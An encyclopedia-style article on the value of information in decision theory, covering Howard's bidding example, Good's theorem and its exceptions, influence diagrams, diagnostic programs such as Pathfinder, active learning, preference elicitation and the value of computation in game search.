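# Value of information in decision theory and AI

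## What a piece of information is worth before a decision

The value of information is the most a decision maker should pay to learn something before choosing. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An oil company can use it to decide whether a seismic survey is worth its price, and a hospital can do the same for a scan. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer who helped found decision analysis (the practical branch of decision theory), gave the idea its standard treatment in a short 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. Computer scientists later used it to choose the next question for a diagnostic program, and to argue that a machine may have reason to let people switch it off.

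The calculation uses the probability a person gives to something before an observation, called the prior, and the probability after it, called the posterior. Bayes's rule turns the prior into the posterior by raising the probability of possibilities that made the observation likely and lowering the probability of the rest. The calculation also uses the expected utility of each choice, which is the average of how good its possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility.

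There was already a measure of information when Howard wrote. Claude Shannon had defined it in 1948 as a reduction in uncertainty, counted in bits, and it depends on probabilities alone. Learning how a fair coin landed yields one bit whether a dollar hangs on the toss or a whole company does. Howard objected that a measure which ignores consequences cannot tell a decision maker how much an uncertainty matters. (Shannon's measure still has its uses as a rule for choosing queries.)

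Others studied the value of information before Ronald Howard. According to Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the central theorem in the 1920s on two manuscript pages that he never published. Leonard Savage proved a form of it in 1954, and Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer treated the value of evidence in 1961. Ronald Howard's own method was to price each uncertainty in a problem by asking what a clairvoyant could charge for resolving it.

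Suppose the decision maker must pick an option d and can first observe some quantity x. With U for utility and E for an expectation, the value of observing x is

VOI(x) = E_x[ max_d E(U | d, x) ] − max_d E(U | d)

The last term is the value of choosing now. E(U | d) is the expected utility of option d under the prior, and max_d takes the highest expected utility among the options. The first term is the expected value of choosing after seeing the result. Inside the brackets, E(U | d, x) is the expected utility of option d under the posterior, given a particular result x. The decision maker again takes the best option, which may differ from one result to the next. E_x then averages these highest expected utilities over the results, weighted by their prior probabilities, because the decision maker has to value the information before seeing the result.

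When x is the quantity the decision maker is unsure about, the formula gives the value of perfect information, which Howard called the value of clairvoyance. When x is a noisy signal about that quantity, such as a forecast, the formula gives the value of imperfect information. The net value of an observation is this value minus the observation's cost, and the observation is worth buying only if its net value is positive.

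The formula gives a difference in utility, while a price is a sum of money. The two agree when utility is linear in money, so that each extra dollar is as good as the last. Otherwise, paying the fee makes a person poorer, which may change how they feel about the remaining risks. Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, give a condition under which simple subtraction still works. They convert each situation into its certain equivalent, the sure sum that the decision maker would accept in its place. They then assume the delta property, which Howard described in 1967, under which adding an amount Δ to every outcome of a gamble raises its certain equivalent by exactly Δ. A fee lowers every outcome by the same amount, so the most one should pay is the certain equivalent with the free observation minus the certain equivalent without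 it. Only linear and exponential utility functions have the delta property.

Valuing information by subtracting certain equivalents can produce a modest but real error. Suppose a woman has $100, her utility is the square root of her wealth, and she is offered a coin toss that would either win her $125 or lose her the whole $100. Without information she declines, since accepting has an expected utility of 7.5 and declining has 10. If a clairvoyant will tell her the result before she decides, her expected utility rises to 12.5, which is the utility of a certain $156.25. Subtracting the $100 she would have by declining gives a fee of $56.25. But the most she could pay without ending up worse off than before is $52.73, because the fee lowers her wealth, and at lower wealth she minds the remaining spread of outcomes more. Someone with linear utility would pay at most $50.

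### Howard's bidding problem

Howard illustrated the method with a company bidding for a contract. Each competitor submits a sealed bid, and the lowest bid wins. The company is uncertain about the cost of the work, C, and the lowest rival bid, L. If its own bid b is below L, its profit is b minus C. Otherwise its profit is zero. The problem is to work out how much the company should pay to learn L or C before it bids.

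Suppose the builder's cost C is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 (in millions of dollars, say), the lowest rival bid L is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the two are independent, and the builder's utility is linear in money. A bid of b wins with probability 1 − b/2 and earns b − 1/2 on average when it wins, so the expected profit is (b − 1/2)(1 − b/2). This is highest at b = 5/4, where it equals 3/4 × 3/8 = 9/32.

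With L in hand, the builder bids a hair under L whenever L is above the average cost of 1/2, and otherwise stays out. The profit is L − 1/2 in the first case and zero in the second, which averages 9/16 over all values of L. So the spy's report doubles the expected profit and is worth 9/32. With C in hand but not L, the best bid is 1 + C/2 and the expected profit is (1 − C/2)²/2, which averages 7/24 over the possible costs. With both figures the builder undercuts L whenever L exceeds C. In ninety-sixths, for ease of comparison:

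| What the builder knows | Best bid | Expected profit | Value of the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither figure | 5/4 | 27/96 | none |
| The cost C | 1 + C/2 | 28/96 | 1/96 |
| The lowest rival bid L | just under L, if L is above 1/2 | 54/96 | 27/96 |
| Both | just under L, if L is above C | 56/96 | 29/96 |

Learning the cost is worth so little because the bid stays between 1 and 3/2 whatever the cost is, and the profit curve is fairly flat around its peak at 5/4.

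The two reports are worth a total of 28/96 when valued separately but 29/96 together, so their values do not simply add. Once the builder has L, learning C is worth 2/96, twice its value alone, because the builder can then turn down a contract that would have lost money or take one that looked unprofitable at the average cost. Both cases arise only when L is below 1. Reports can also overlap, as when a second spy brings the same figure and adds nothing. An analyst therefore has to value a package of observations as a whole.

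The example also supports Howard's complaint about bits. If each report places its figure within a band one hundredth wide, the report on L removes about 7.6 bits of uncertainty and the report on C about 6.6. The report on L is worth roughly 27 times as much, although it removes only one more bit.

A rumour is worth less than the exact figure. Suppose an informant reports only whether L is above or below 1, and is right 90 percent of the time. If the report is "above", the builder still bids 5/4, but if it is "below", the best bid drops to about 0.81. Averaged over both reports, the tip is worth 1/72, about a twentieth of what the spy could charge. If the informant is right only 80 percent of the time, the tip is worth nothing, because the builder can do no better than to bid 5/4 whatever the informant reports.

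### Why free information cannot hurt

None of these values is negative, and that is no accident of the numbers. The statistician I. J. Good gave the general result in a note of 1967: an observation that costs nothing cannot lower the expected utility of a decision. Take any option d. After every result x, the best option then available has an expected utility at least as high as that of d. Averaging over the results preserves the inequality, so

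E_x[ max_d′ E(U | d′, x) ] ≥ E_x[ E(U | d, x) ] = E(U | d)

The equality on the right holds because the posteriors average back to the prior. The line is true of every d, including the option that was best beforehand, so the value of information is at least zero. Informally, a person can always look and then do what she would have done without the information. Skyrms writes the proof as a change in the order of two operations. Choosing now takes the maximum of a sum, while choosing later takes the sum of the maxima, which can never be smaller.

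Ramsey had already shown the value of an observation with a graph that plots the expected utility of the best available option against the probability p of some proposition. With a fixed list of options, each option is a straight line, and the upper edge of the lines forms a convex curve showing the expected utility of the best option at each p. An observation replaces p with one of several posteriors that average to p. If there are two possible posteriors, the chord joining their points on the curve lies on or above the curve at p, and the vertical gap there is the value of the observation. The argument also covers imperfect information, because Ramsey drew the graph for an observation that shifts the probability of the proposition without settling it. He let the options vary continuously, in such a way that the best one changes whenever p does, which gives any relevant observation a positive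 value.

The value is zero when the same option is best, or tied for best, after every possible result. This includes the case where a person is already certain of the result. The 80 percent tip is relevant and changes the builder's probabilities, but it has no value because 5/4 remains as good a bid as any. For a yes-or-no choice, Heckerman and colleagues express the condition as a threshold. The decision maker should act if the probability of some hypothesis is above a certain level, so a test has no value if every possible result leaves the probability on the same side of that level.

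The theorem also implies that a noisy signal about L is never worth more than L itself. A builder who already has the tip cannot lose by learning L for free. Once the builder knows L, the tip is redundant, so L alone must be worth at least as much as the tip.

The guarantee applies only to expected value, so information can still lead to a worse result in a particular case. An informant who is right 90 percent of the time is wrong one time in ten, and a builder who cuts the bid to 0.81 when the rivals' lowest was 1.6 earns less than a higher winning bid would have brought. The theorem shows that such losses cannot be expected to outweigh the gains. It also compares only two options, choosing after one observation and choosing without it. Skyrms points out that someone who always delayed a decision for one more free observation would never decide.

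### Where the theorem fails

Good's proof assumes that looking doesn't change the world. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When it comes, he is sure the match is dry because he lit it earlier to check. The test was free and accurate, but it used up the match. Looking can also lower the chance of success. Suppose a photographer wants a picture, worth 1 to her, of a bird hidden in one of two bushes, and can aim at only one of them. She thinks the bird is in the left bush with probability 0.75, so aiming there without checking has an expected utility of 0.75. If she walks over to check, she will learn which bush it is in, but she will scare it away with probability 0.4, so her expected utility falls to 0.60.

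The proof also assumes that utility depends only on what happens, not on what the decision maker knows. A passenger in a taxi on the way to a mystery play might pay the driver not to reveal the murderer, because she wants to remain ignorant until the last act. The theorem still holds if we count the spoiled evening as a cost of the observation, since the information was then never free. The same reply works for the match. The reply is fair, but it makes the theorem less useful as advice, since one must first find out whether an observation has hidden costs of this kind.

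Free information can have negative value for someone who doesn't have a single prior. Some philosophers and statisticians hold that a person with little evidence should work with a set of probabilities, and one cautious rule for such a person is to choose the option whose worst expected utility across the set is highest. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and a bent coin of entirely unknown bias, and a bet that costs $4 pays $10 if the two land alike. The chance of a match is 1/2 whatever the bias, so the bet has an expected gain of $1 and the cautious person takes it. Now suppose she sees the fair coin before deciding. If it shows heads, the chance of a match is the bent coin's chance of heads, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and if it shows tails, the chance of a match is just as uncertain. In the worst case she would lose the whole $4, so she declines the bet either way. Since she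 can foresee this, she would pay up to $1 to avoid seeing the fair coin before she decides.

Statisticians use the term dilation for this spreading of a sharp probability into a range. Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance Is Bliss* that people who represent their uncertainty by a set of probabilities sometimes do better to ignore information, even when it is relevant to the prediction they have to make. Bradley and Steele similarly conclude in *Can free evidence be bad?* that Good's theorem does not carry over to imprecise beliefs and desires under the plausible decision rules for them. They find this puzzling because paying to avoid free evidence seems irrational, while having imprecise beliefs does not. They acknowledge that much depends on how one treats a sequence of choices. In the coin example, a person who could commit in advance to taking the bet could look at the fair coin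 and lose nothing.

Another assumption is that the decision maker will use the observation properly and is certain of doing so. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a parasite in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. Much more ordinary doubts also violate the assumption. In *Rational Aversion to Information*, Neth argues that people have good reasons to be uncertain how they will update, and that rationality can then require them to reject free and relevant information. For the builder, a tip from an informant who is always right about whether L is above 1 is worth 3/96. But suppose the builder might mix up the answer and then act on it with full confidence. A mix-up would reduce the expected profit to 12/96, compared with 27/96 without the tip, so the builder should refuse the tip if the probability of a mix-up is above one in six.

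Skyrms shows that the theorem requires only that a person trust her future opinion, not that she update perfectly on a tidy piece of evidence. She trusts it if, on the supposition that her probability for something will be 0.7, her probability for it now is 0.7. Nobody has to specify what experience will change her opinion. *The value of cost-free uncertain evidence* (2021) extends the theorem to evidence that the person is unsure of and represents as a set of likelihood ratios, which measure how strongly it favours one possibility over another. Skyrms's example of someone who lacks this trust is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are safe. He does not now regard that later opinion as a guide to whether they are, so he has good reason to avoid hearing the song.

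In evidential decision theory, even someone who updates perfectly may refuse free information. An act's worth in this theory depends on how good the news would be that one had performed it, so an act gets credit for outcomes that it indicates but does not cause. Skyrms tests this on Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she expected a man to take only that box, and nothing if she expected him to also take a transparent box containing $1,000. If she is right 60 percent of the time, a follower of the evidential theory expects $600,000 from taking one box and $401,000 from taking both, so he takes one. Now she offers him a free peek into the opaque box. Whatever he sees, he will then take both boxes, which is bad news about what the opaque box contains. Accepting the peek lowers his expectation to $401,000, so he declines. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still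 holds in causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about. Good's proof relies on a separation between acts and states of the world that the evidential theory drops.

Good's decision maker also has no opponents. In a game, a player can lose because others know she is informed. For example, traders may refuse to deal with someone who has seen a company's accounts before they have.

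## Choosing the next test in influence diagrams and expert systems

The builder in the bidding problem had one decision and two unknowns, so a page of arithmetic was enough to value every report. A doctor may have dozens of tests to choose from and may order them one after another, and each may bear on several diseases. To value a test in such a problem, an analyst first has to write down which unknowns depend on which, and what the doctor will know at each choice. The usual notation is the influence diagram, which comes from Howard and Matheson's *Influence Diagrams* (2005), first published in the early 1980s.

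An influence diagram is a graph with ovals for unknown quantities, rectangles for decisions and a rounded rectangle for utility. An arrow into an oval means that quantity's probabilities depend on whatever the arrow comes from. An arrow into a rectangle means the decision maker will know that quantity when she chooses. No route along the arrows may lead back to its starting point.

Shachter's *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams* gives the example of a woman choosing a holiday activity. Arrows run from the weather to the forecast, and from both the weather and the activity to her satisfaction. If she will see the forecast before she pays a deposit, another arrow runs from the forecast to the activity. The value of the forecast is the value of the diagram with that arrow minus its value without it. To find what a clairvoyant could charge for revealing the weather, one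 adds an arrow from the weather to the activity, solves the diagram again and takes the difference.

Suppose a traveler is choosing between camping and a city break, and the chance of sun is 0.6. Camping is worth 100 in sun and nothing in rain, while the city break is worth 50 either way. With no arrow into the decision, she camps, for an expected value of 60. With an arrow from a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time, she camps only if it predicts sun, and the expected value rises to 70. With an arrow from the weather itself, it rises to 80. The forecast is therefore worth 10, and perfect information about the weather is worth 20.

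To solve a diagram, one removes its nodes one at a time, averaging over the possible values of each unknown and taking the best option for each decision given what the decision maker knows. If an arrow runs from the weather to the activity, one picks the activity before averaging over the weather instead of after. Skyrms's proof of Good's theorem uses the same reversal.

Some arrows cannot be added to an influence diagram because they would close a loop. Shachter describes a patient with suspected herpes encephalitis who must decide whether to take a drug with serious side effects. Before deciding, she cannot learn whether she will recover, because the drug affects her recovery. The remedy is to split recovery into the treatment she chooses and how she would fare with and without the drug, which her choice cannot alter and a clairvoyant could tell her. The diagram also has a rectangle for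 a brain biopsy, with an arrow to severe complications, so the calculation includes the test's harm as well as the information it yields.

### Observations that cannot matter

The arrows in an influence diagram often show that an observation is worthless before anyone has supplied a probability. The observation is worthless if what the decision maker already knows blocks every path from it to the utility, following arrows in either direction. A known quantity in the middle of a path normally blocks it. For instance, someone planning a holiday who already knows the weather learns nothing more about her holiday from the forecast.

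The exception is a node where two arrows meet head to head, which blocks a path only while it and everything downstream of it remain unknown. In another of Shachter's examples, a woman visiting a friend starts to sneeze and fears she has a cold, then notices scratches on the furniture. Scratches normally have no bearing on colds, but once she has sneezed, they suggest that a cat has set off her allergy, which makes a cold less likely.

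To test an observation, one draws an arrow from it to the decision. The observation has no value if the decision and everything else known when making it together block every path from the observation to the utilities that the decision can affect. Earlier researchers had shown that this test never rules out an observation that has value. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved that the test is also complete for problems with a single decision. If it does not rule out an observation, some choice of probabilities and utilities for the same graph gives that observation positive value, so no test based only on the arrows can rule out more. The observation may still have no value under the actual probabilities and utilities, as with the builder's 80 percent tip, which the test does not rule out.

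Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to predict what a machine-learning system will rely on when it is trained to maximise an objective. In their example, a university wants a model to predict applicants' grades without treating applicants differently by gender or race. They assume that race affects which high school an applicant attended, that the school affects the quality of the education, and that education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. The model receives the applicant's high school and gender. The test rules out gender because no path leads from it to the grade, but it doesn't rule out the high school. The model therefore has an incentive to use the school but not gender.

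Race is not an input to the model, and adding it would not improve predictions when the school is already an input, so race has no value of information. But the best predictions can still vary with race, because race affects the school and the school affects the prediction. Everitt and colleagues call this a response incentive. If the university withholds the school from the model, the response incentive disappears, although adding race could then improve predictions. All these conclusions depend on which arrows the analyst left out of the diagram. If gender did affect grades in the real cohort, the diagram and its conclusion about gender would be wrong.

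*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extended the completeness proof to problems with several decisions, provided that one can find the best rule for each decision without knowing the rules used for earlier ones. Researchers have applied such graphical tests to the fairness of AI systems and to the safety of systems that learn their own reward.

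An analyst can also use the graph to rank observations by value before estimating any numbers, and so decide which unknowns deserve careful study. Poh and Horvitz (2013) show in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* that if knowing X would block every path from Y to the utility, and the decision affects neither X nor Y, then learning X is worth at least as much as learning Y. In a chain of causes leading to the utility, variables closer to the utility are therefore at least as valuable to learn as those further back.

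### Diagnostic programs from Gorry to Pathfinder

Programs were choosing medical tests by their value before influence diagrams existed. Gorry and Barnett (1968), in *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer*, described a program that weighs the value of further evidence against the cost of obtaining it and the risk of a wrong diagnosis. Anthony Gorry had written the program for a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Octo Barnett, a physician, supplied the data. The user enters a prior probability for each disease, the probability of each symptom given each disease, the cost of each test, and the loss from mistaking any one disease for any other. The program updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule as results come in. As Gorry explains in *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967), it requests another test as long as some test's expected value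 exceeds its cost, and otherwise makes a diagnosis.

That expected value is hard to compute because the worth of a test depends on which tests may follow it. Gorry's thesis, *A System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1967), counts the situations that a full plan would have to cover. With ten yes-or-no tests, there are 20 possible situations after the first test, 5,760 after the third and 967,680 after the fifth. Gorry therefore looked only a few tests ahead and valued each situation at that depth as if the doctor had to make a diagnosis there. He recognized that this was a flaw, since the doctor can usually order more tests. A patient may never get a chest X-ray because tuberculosis seems unlikely, even though the X-ray would have shown it to be very likely.

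Under the myopic rule, the program looks only one test ahead. It computes the net value of information for each available test as if a diagnosis had to be made right after that test. If the highest net value is positive, the program recommends that test and repeats the calculation after the result.

According to Henrion, Breese and Horvitz in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems*, many AI researchers soon lost interest in decision theory, partly because the computation seemed hopelessly hard and the theory seemed unable to express enough of what experts know. Influence diagrams, and the related belief networks that contain only unknowns, helped revive that interest. One of the larger results was Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases that researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California began in 1983. General pathologists find these diseases hard to diagnose.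 In one study of almost 9,000 malignant lymphomas, specialists had to change the general pathologists' diagnosis in as many as 65 percent of cases for certain diseases.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992), in *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, report that Pathfinder covers more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, most of them visible under a microscope. The final version needs 74,854 probabilities. Bharat Nathwani, the project's expert pathologist, supplied 13,736 of them, and the program derived the rest.

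Nathwani also supplied the utilities, one for each pairing of a true disease with a diagnosis. They had to cover both a needless course of antibiotics and a missed case of Hodgkin's disease, which is often fatal, so the team measured them all in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. Nathwani would pay about $20 to avoid one micromort, so an outcome he would pay $100 to avoid counted as five micromorts.

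Pathfinder chooses its questions by the myopic rule. In one session, a pathologist reported that follicles filled more than 90 percent of the section, lay back to back and showed prominent polarity. The program recommended looking for monocytoid cells, which separate early AIDS from a benign overgrowth of follicles and can be checked at negligible cost. The cells were prominent, leaving early AIDS as the only diagnosis.

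The team did not let the program recommend a diagnosis, because the best diagnosis could change with the patient's preferences. The program's choice of questions seemed less sensitive to preferences. In an informal study, the team replaced Nathwani's utilities with a crude scale that counted only whether a diagnosis correctly classed the disease as benign or malignant, and the program often recommended similar questions.

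### How well Pathfinder diagnosed

In *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (1991), Heckerman and Nathwani compared two versions of Pathfinder on 53 cases that community pathologists had referred to Nathwani. The first version treated all features as independent once the disease was known, while the second represented the dependencies among them. A community pathologist who had recently trained under Nathwani examined the slides and entered the same features into both. Nathwani then rated the two sets of probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version produced each set. The average ratings were 7.99 for the first version and 8.94 for the second.

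Heckerman and Nathwani also checked whether the difference would matter to a patient. They compared each version's best diagnosis with the one that followed from the probabilities Nathwani himself had assessed from the same list of features.

| | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average rating by Nathwani | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Diagnoses that agreed with his | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
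| Average loss per case, in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

At $20 per micromort, the improvement was worth about $6,000 a case, and building the second version took about 40 extra hours. But all of the loss came from the few cases in which a version disagreed with Nathwani, and a permutation test gave an 8 percent probability of a difference that large arising by chance.

The study judged Pathfinder against Nathwani, the expert whose knowledge had gone into the program. It therefore shows that Pathfinder could reproduce Nathwani's judgement from a list of features, but not that it found the true disease. Heckerman and Nathwani chose this standard because, in an earlier study that used the true disease, the features that a non-specialist missed or misread had completely hidden the difference between the versions. They concluded that the second version was at least as accurate as its expert, which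 is a generous reading of only three disagreements.

None of these results measures how well Pathfinder chose its questions. The pathologist could consult the program's suggestions when she was unsure what to enter next, but nobody compared them with another way of choosing questions. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani's only comment on the quality of the questions is that their expert was almost always impressed by them.

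### When looking one test ahead fails

The case against the myopic rule is easiest to see in a smaller model, which Heckerman and colleagues set out in their 1991 paper with Middleton. A patient either has a disease or does not, and the doctor either treats or does not. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient and C the cost of treating a healthy one, each compared with leaving that patient alone. If the probability of disease is p, treatment gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)C. The two are equal at

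p* = C / (C + B)

and the doctor should treat only above this threshold. If missing the disease is nine times as bad as treating needlessly, for example, the threshold is 0.1.

Suppose that the disease has a probability of 0.1 and that B and C are both 1,000, so the threshold is 0.5. Two tests cost 10 each. Each is positive in 80 percent of the sick and 20 percent of the healthy, and the two results are independent once we know whether the patient is sick. A positive result on one test raises the probability of disease to 0.31, which is still below the threshold. The doctor would not treat whatever the result, so either test alone is worth 0. Each test therefore has a net value of −10, and a doctor following the myopic rule stops without ordering either.

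Two positive results raise the probability of disease to 0.64, high enough that the doctor should treat. Of all patients tested, 6.4 percent are sick and test positive twice, and 3.6 percent are healthy and test positive twice. The two tests together are worth 0.064 × 1,000 − 0.036 × 1,000 = 28 and cost 20, for a net gain of 8. The doctor can do better by ordering the second test only if the first is positive, which happens 26 percent of the time. The expected cost then falls to 12.6, and the net gain rises to 15.4.

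The myopic rule may stop testing too early, but it never continues when acting immediately would be better. If a test has positive net value, taking it and then acting is already better than acting now, and the option of further tests can only help. The rule may still pick the wrong test. Heckerman and colleagues therefore follow the myopic rule for as long as it recommends a test, and look further ahead only when it would stop.

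At that point their method ranks the remaining tests by net value and computes the value of the first test, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than it costs, the doctor takes the first test on the list and the calculation starts again. With n tests there are only n sets to value. In the example, the first set has a net value of −10 and the second 8, so the doctor takes the first test.

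Valuing even one large set exactly takes work, since m yes-or-no tests have 2^m possible combinations of results. Heckerman and colleagues avoid this by giving each result a weight of evidence, the logarithm of how much likelier that result is in the sick than in the healthy. The weights of independent tests add up, and the doctor should treat if their sum W exceeds a threshold W*, which depends on p* and the prior. When the prior is below p*, so that the doctor would otherwise not treat, and utility is linear in money, the value of the set is

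p B P(W > W* | sick) − (1 − p) C P(W > W* | healthy)

By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve. Its mean and variance are the sums of the separate means and variances, so the program can look up both probabilities in a standard table. For ten tests like those in the example, the approximate value is about 95 and the exact value is 91. Perfect knowledge of the disease would be worth 100. The bell curve fits poorly when there are only a few tests, but then the program can add up the combinations directly.

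The ranking is a weak point of the method. Tests that cannot change the decision on their own all have a value of zero, so their order depends only on their cost. If the example included a third test that cost 5 and had nothing to do with the disease, that test would come first on the list. The full set of three would have a net value of 3, and a doctor following the method would begin with the useless test. The graphical test would have removed it beforehand. The method also requires a yes-or-no hypothesis and a yes-or-no decision, so a program like Pathfinder would have to reduce its 60 diseases to two categories, such as benign and malignant.

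Defenders of the myopic rule reply that failures of this kind are rare in practice. The main evidence is the program for congenital heart disease in Gorry and Barnett's *Experience with a Model of Sequential Diagnosis* (1968). Heckerman and colleagues report that looking only one test ahead did not significantly reduce the program's diagnostic accuracy. They also cite a proof by Kalagnanam and Henrion that the myopic rule is optimal when utility is linear and each hypothesis fixes the evidence with certainty, a condition that few medical tests meet. The rule may also be less likely to fail in a program with many diseases than in the two-test example, because a single finding has more chances to change which diagnosis is best. But one heart program, a special case and one expert's favorable impression are weak evidence. Heckerman and colleagues wrote in 1991 that the accuracy of myopic analyses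 had been little studied. They hoped that others would compare the myopic rule with their own method, and they expected the results to vary by field.

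## Choosing what to label, what to ask and how long to compute

Pathfinder started with a finished model of lymph node disease and chose what to observe about one patient. A program that learns from examples must first build its model, and somebody usually has to label the examples, for instance by marking which e-mails are spam. In active learning, the program chooses which examples people label. The rationale, according to *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010), is that a program that picks its own training data can reach higher accuracy with fewer labels. *Breaking Boundaries* (Kapoor and Horvitz, 2009) combines active learning with diagnosis, so that a program can weigh another training label against another test on the case at hand.

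A common rule is to label the example with the highest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty, measured in bits. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed information gain as a measure of an experiment in 1956, and David MacKay applied it to the choice of training data in 1992. Like Shannon's measure, the rule ignores the cost of mistakes. In *Selective Supervision*, Kapoor, Horvitz and Basu (2007) instead choose which examples to label by the expected reduction in the cost of errors, minus the cost of labelling.

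The two rules can lead to different choices even when all errors are equally bad. Suppose a spam filter has to sort one odd e-mail, which is spam with probability 0.5, and 200 copies of another message, which is spam with probability 0.1. Each misfiled e-mail costs 1. A label for the odd e-mail yields one bit of information and prevents half an error on average. A label for one of the copies yields only 0.47 bits, but it shows how to sort all 200 and prevents 20 errors on average. If a label costs 1, the odd e-mail isn't worth labelling.

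The stakes matter as much as the number of cases. Suppose a drug is worth +10 to most patients and −100 to the 10 percent who are allergic to it. Giving it to everyone has an expected utility of −1, so without more information a doctor should withhold it, for a utility of 0. If she asks about the allergy first, she can give the drug to the other 90 percent, for an expected utility of 9. The question is therefore worth 9, although it yields only 0.47 bits of information, less than the full bit from a question about an irrelevant trait that half of all patients have, which is worth nothing.

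Counting only bits about the allergy rules out the irrelevant trait, but a question can still yield information and be worth nothing. If the drug were worth +5 to allergic patients instead of −100, the allergy question would still yield 0.47 bits, even though the doctor should give the drug whatever the answer.

The two measures agree for one kind of decision. Suppose a forecaster has to announce a probability for each possibility and receives the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true one. Her best policy is to announce what she believes, and her expected payoff is then minus her uncertainty, so an observation is worth exactly its information gain. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to derive information gain as a special case. Information gain is a reasonable choice when the decisions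 that a learner's model will be used for are not yet known.

### Questions about what a person wants

The discussion so far has assumed that the utilities are known. Pathfinder used one expert's utilities for every patient, and clinics have often applied a similar uniform rule, such as recommending prenatal testing to all women over 35. But the tests for Down's syndrome can cause a miscarriage, and women differ in how they weigh that outcome against having a child with the condition. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) treats a patient's utilities as unknown, with a prior drawn from other patients. A question about her preferences then has a value of information, just as a medical test does.

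Their model of prenatal testing has 108 outcomes, far too many to ask a patient about each one. Each question offers the patient a choice between one outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise. Her answer shows whether her utility for the certain outcome is above or below s, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

The program also has to choose s. If only one utility is unknown, each plan's expected utility plotted against it is a straight line, as in Ramsey's graph. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the most valuable s lies where the lines for two plans cross. Suppose a patient's utility for treatment A is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and her utility for treatment B is known to be 0.2. Asking whether her utility for A is above 0.5 yields one bit of information but is worth nothing, because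 even after a "no", A averages 0.25 and is still the better choice. Asking whether it is above 0.2 yields only 0.72 bits but is worth 0.02, as much as learning her utility for A exactly.

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on utilities that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women, using four fifths of the women to form the prior and the rest as patients. The program stopped asking questions when the expected loss from an immediate recommendation fell below a threshold. With the looser of two thresholds, it asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss compared with her best plan was 0.01 to 0.04. With the stricter threshold, it asked an average of 5.9 to 9.0 questions, and the average loss was at most 0.015. Some individual losses were much larger, including one of 0.28 under the looser threshold. Because the answers came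 from recorded utilities, the test did not capture the inconsistency of people answering such questions live.

### Treating a calculation as an observation

A chess program can value a deeper search of a move as one would value a medical test, by assigning probabilities to the possible results. The search adds no new observations of the board, so it would be worthless to an ideal reasoner, which would already know the result of every calculation. A real program doesn't have the result until it runs the search, so the search can be worth running. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), James Matheson applied the value of information to computation in 1968. I. J. Good independently proposed the idea for chess in the same year.

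Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea around 1990 and applied it to the board game Othello. *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2018) states their definition of the value of a computation, which is the expected improvement in the final choice from running it and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The program should stop computing and act when no computation has positive value.

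Suppose a program rates one move at 10 and another at 8, and a deeper search would change the second rating to 5 or 11 with equal probability. If the rating falls to 5, the program still plays the first move. If it rises to 11, the program switches and gains 1. The search is worth 0.5 minus the value of the time it takes. If the search could only change the rating to 7 or 9, it would be worth nothing, even if it improved the estimate, because the program would play the first move either way. As in diagnosis, the myopic rule may stop too early, because it often takes more than one search to change which move is rated highest.

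In 2006, Go programs began to use another method, which borrows from the theory of bandit problems. In such a problem, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. The Go programs treated each possible move as a machine and each simulated game as a pull of its lever. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model because the gambler loses real money on a bad machine, whereas a simulated defeat is no worse for a program than a simulated win. Programs that follow bandit rules therefore simulate low-rated moves too little, and the rules don't specify when to stop simulating and play.

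The best rule for many bandit problems gives each machine a score that ignores the other machines, but Hay and colleagues show that no such score exists for computations. Suppose move A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, move B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and examining either move to learn its value subtracts 0.2 from the program's payoff. If the program also has a move worth exactly 0, it should examine A first, for a net gain of 0.05 against about 0.01 for starting with B. If the known move is worth 1, it should start with B, for a net gain of 0.20 against 0.14 for starting with A.

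Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If perfect information is worth 0.5 and a simulation costs 0.01, the average cannot exceed 50. A particular run can still go on much longer. Suppose one move wins half the time and another wins either a third or two thirds of the time. Whenever the second move's simulated wins and losses balance, the probabilities of those two rates return to their starting values, so if a simulation was worth running at the start, another is worth running now, however many have already been run.

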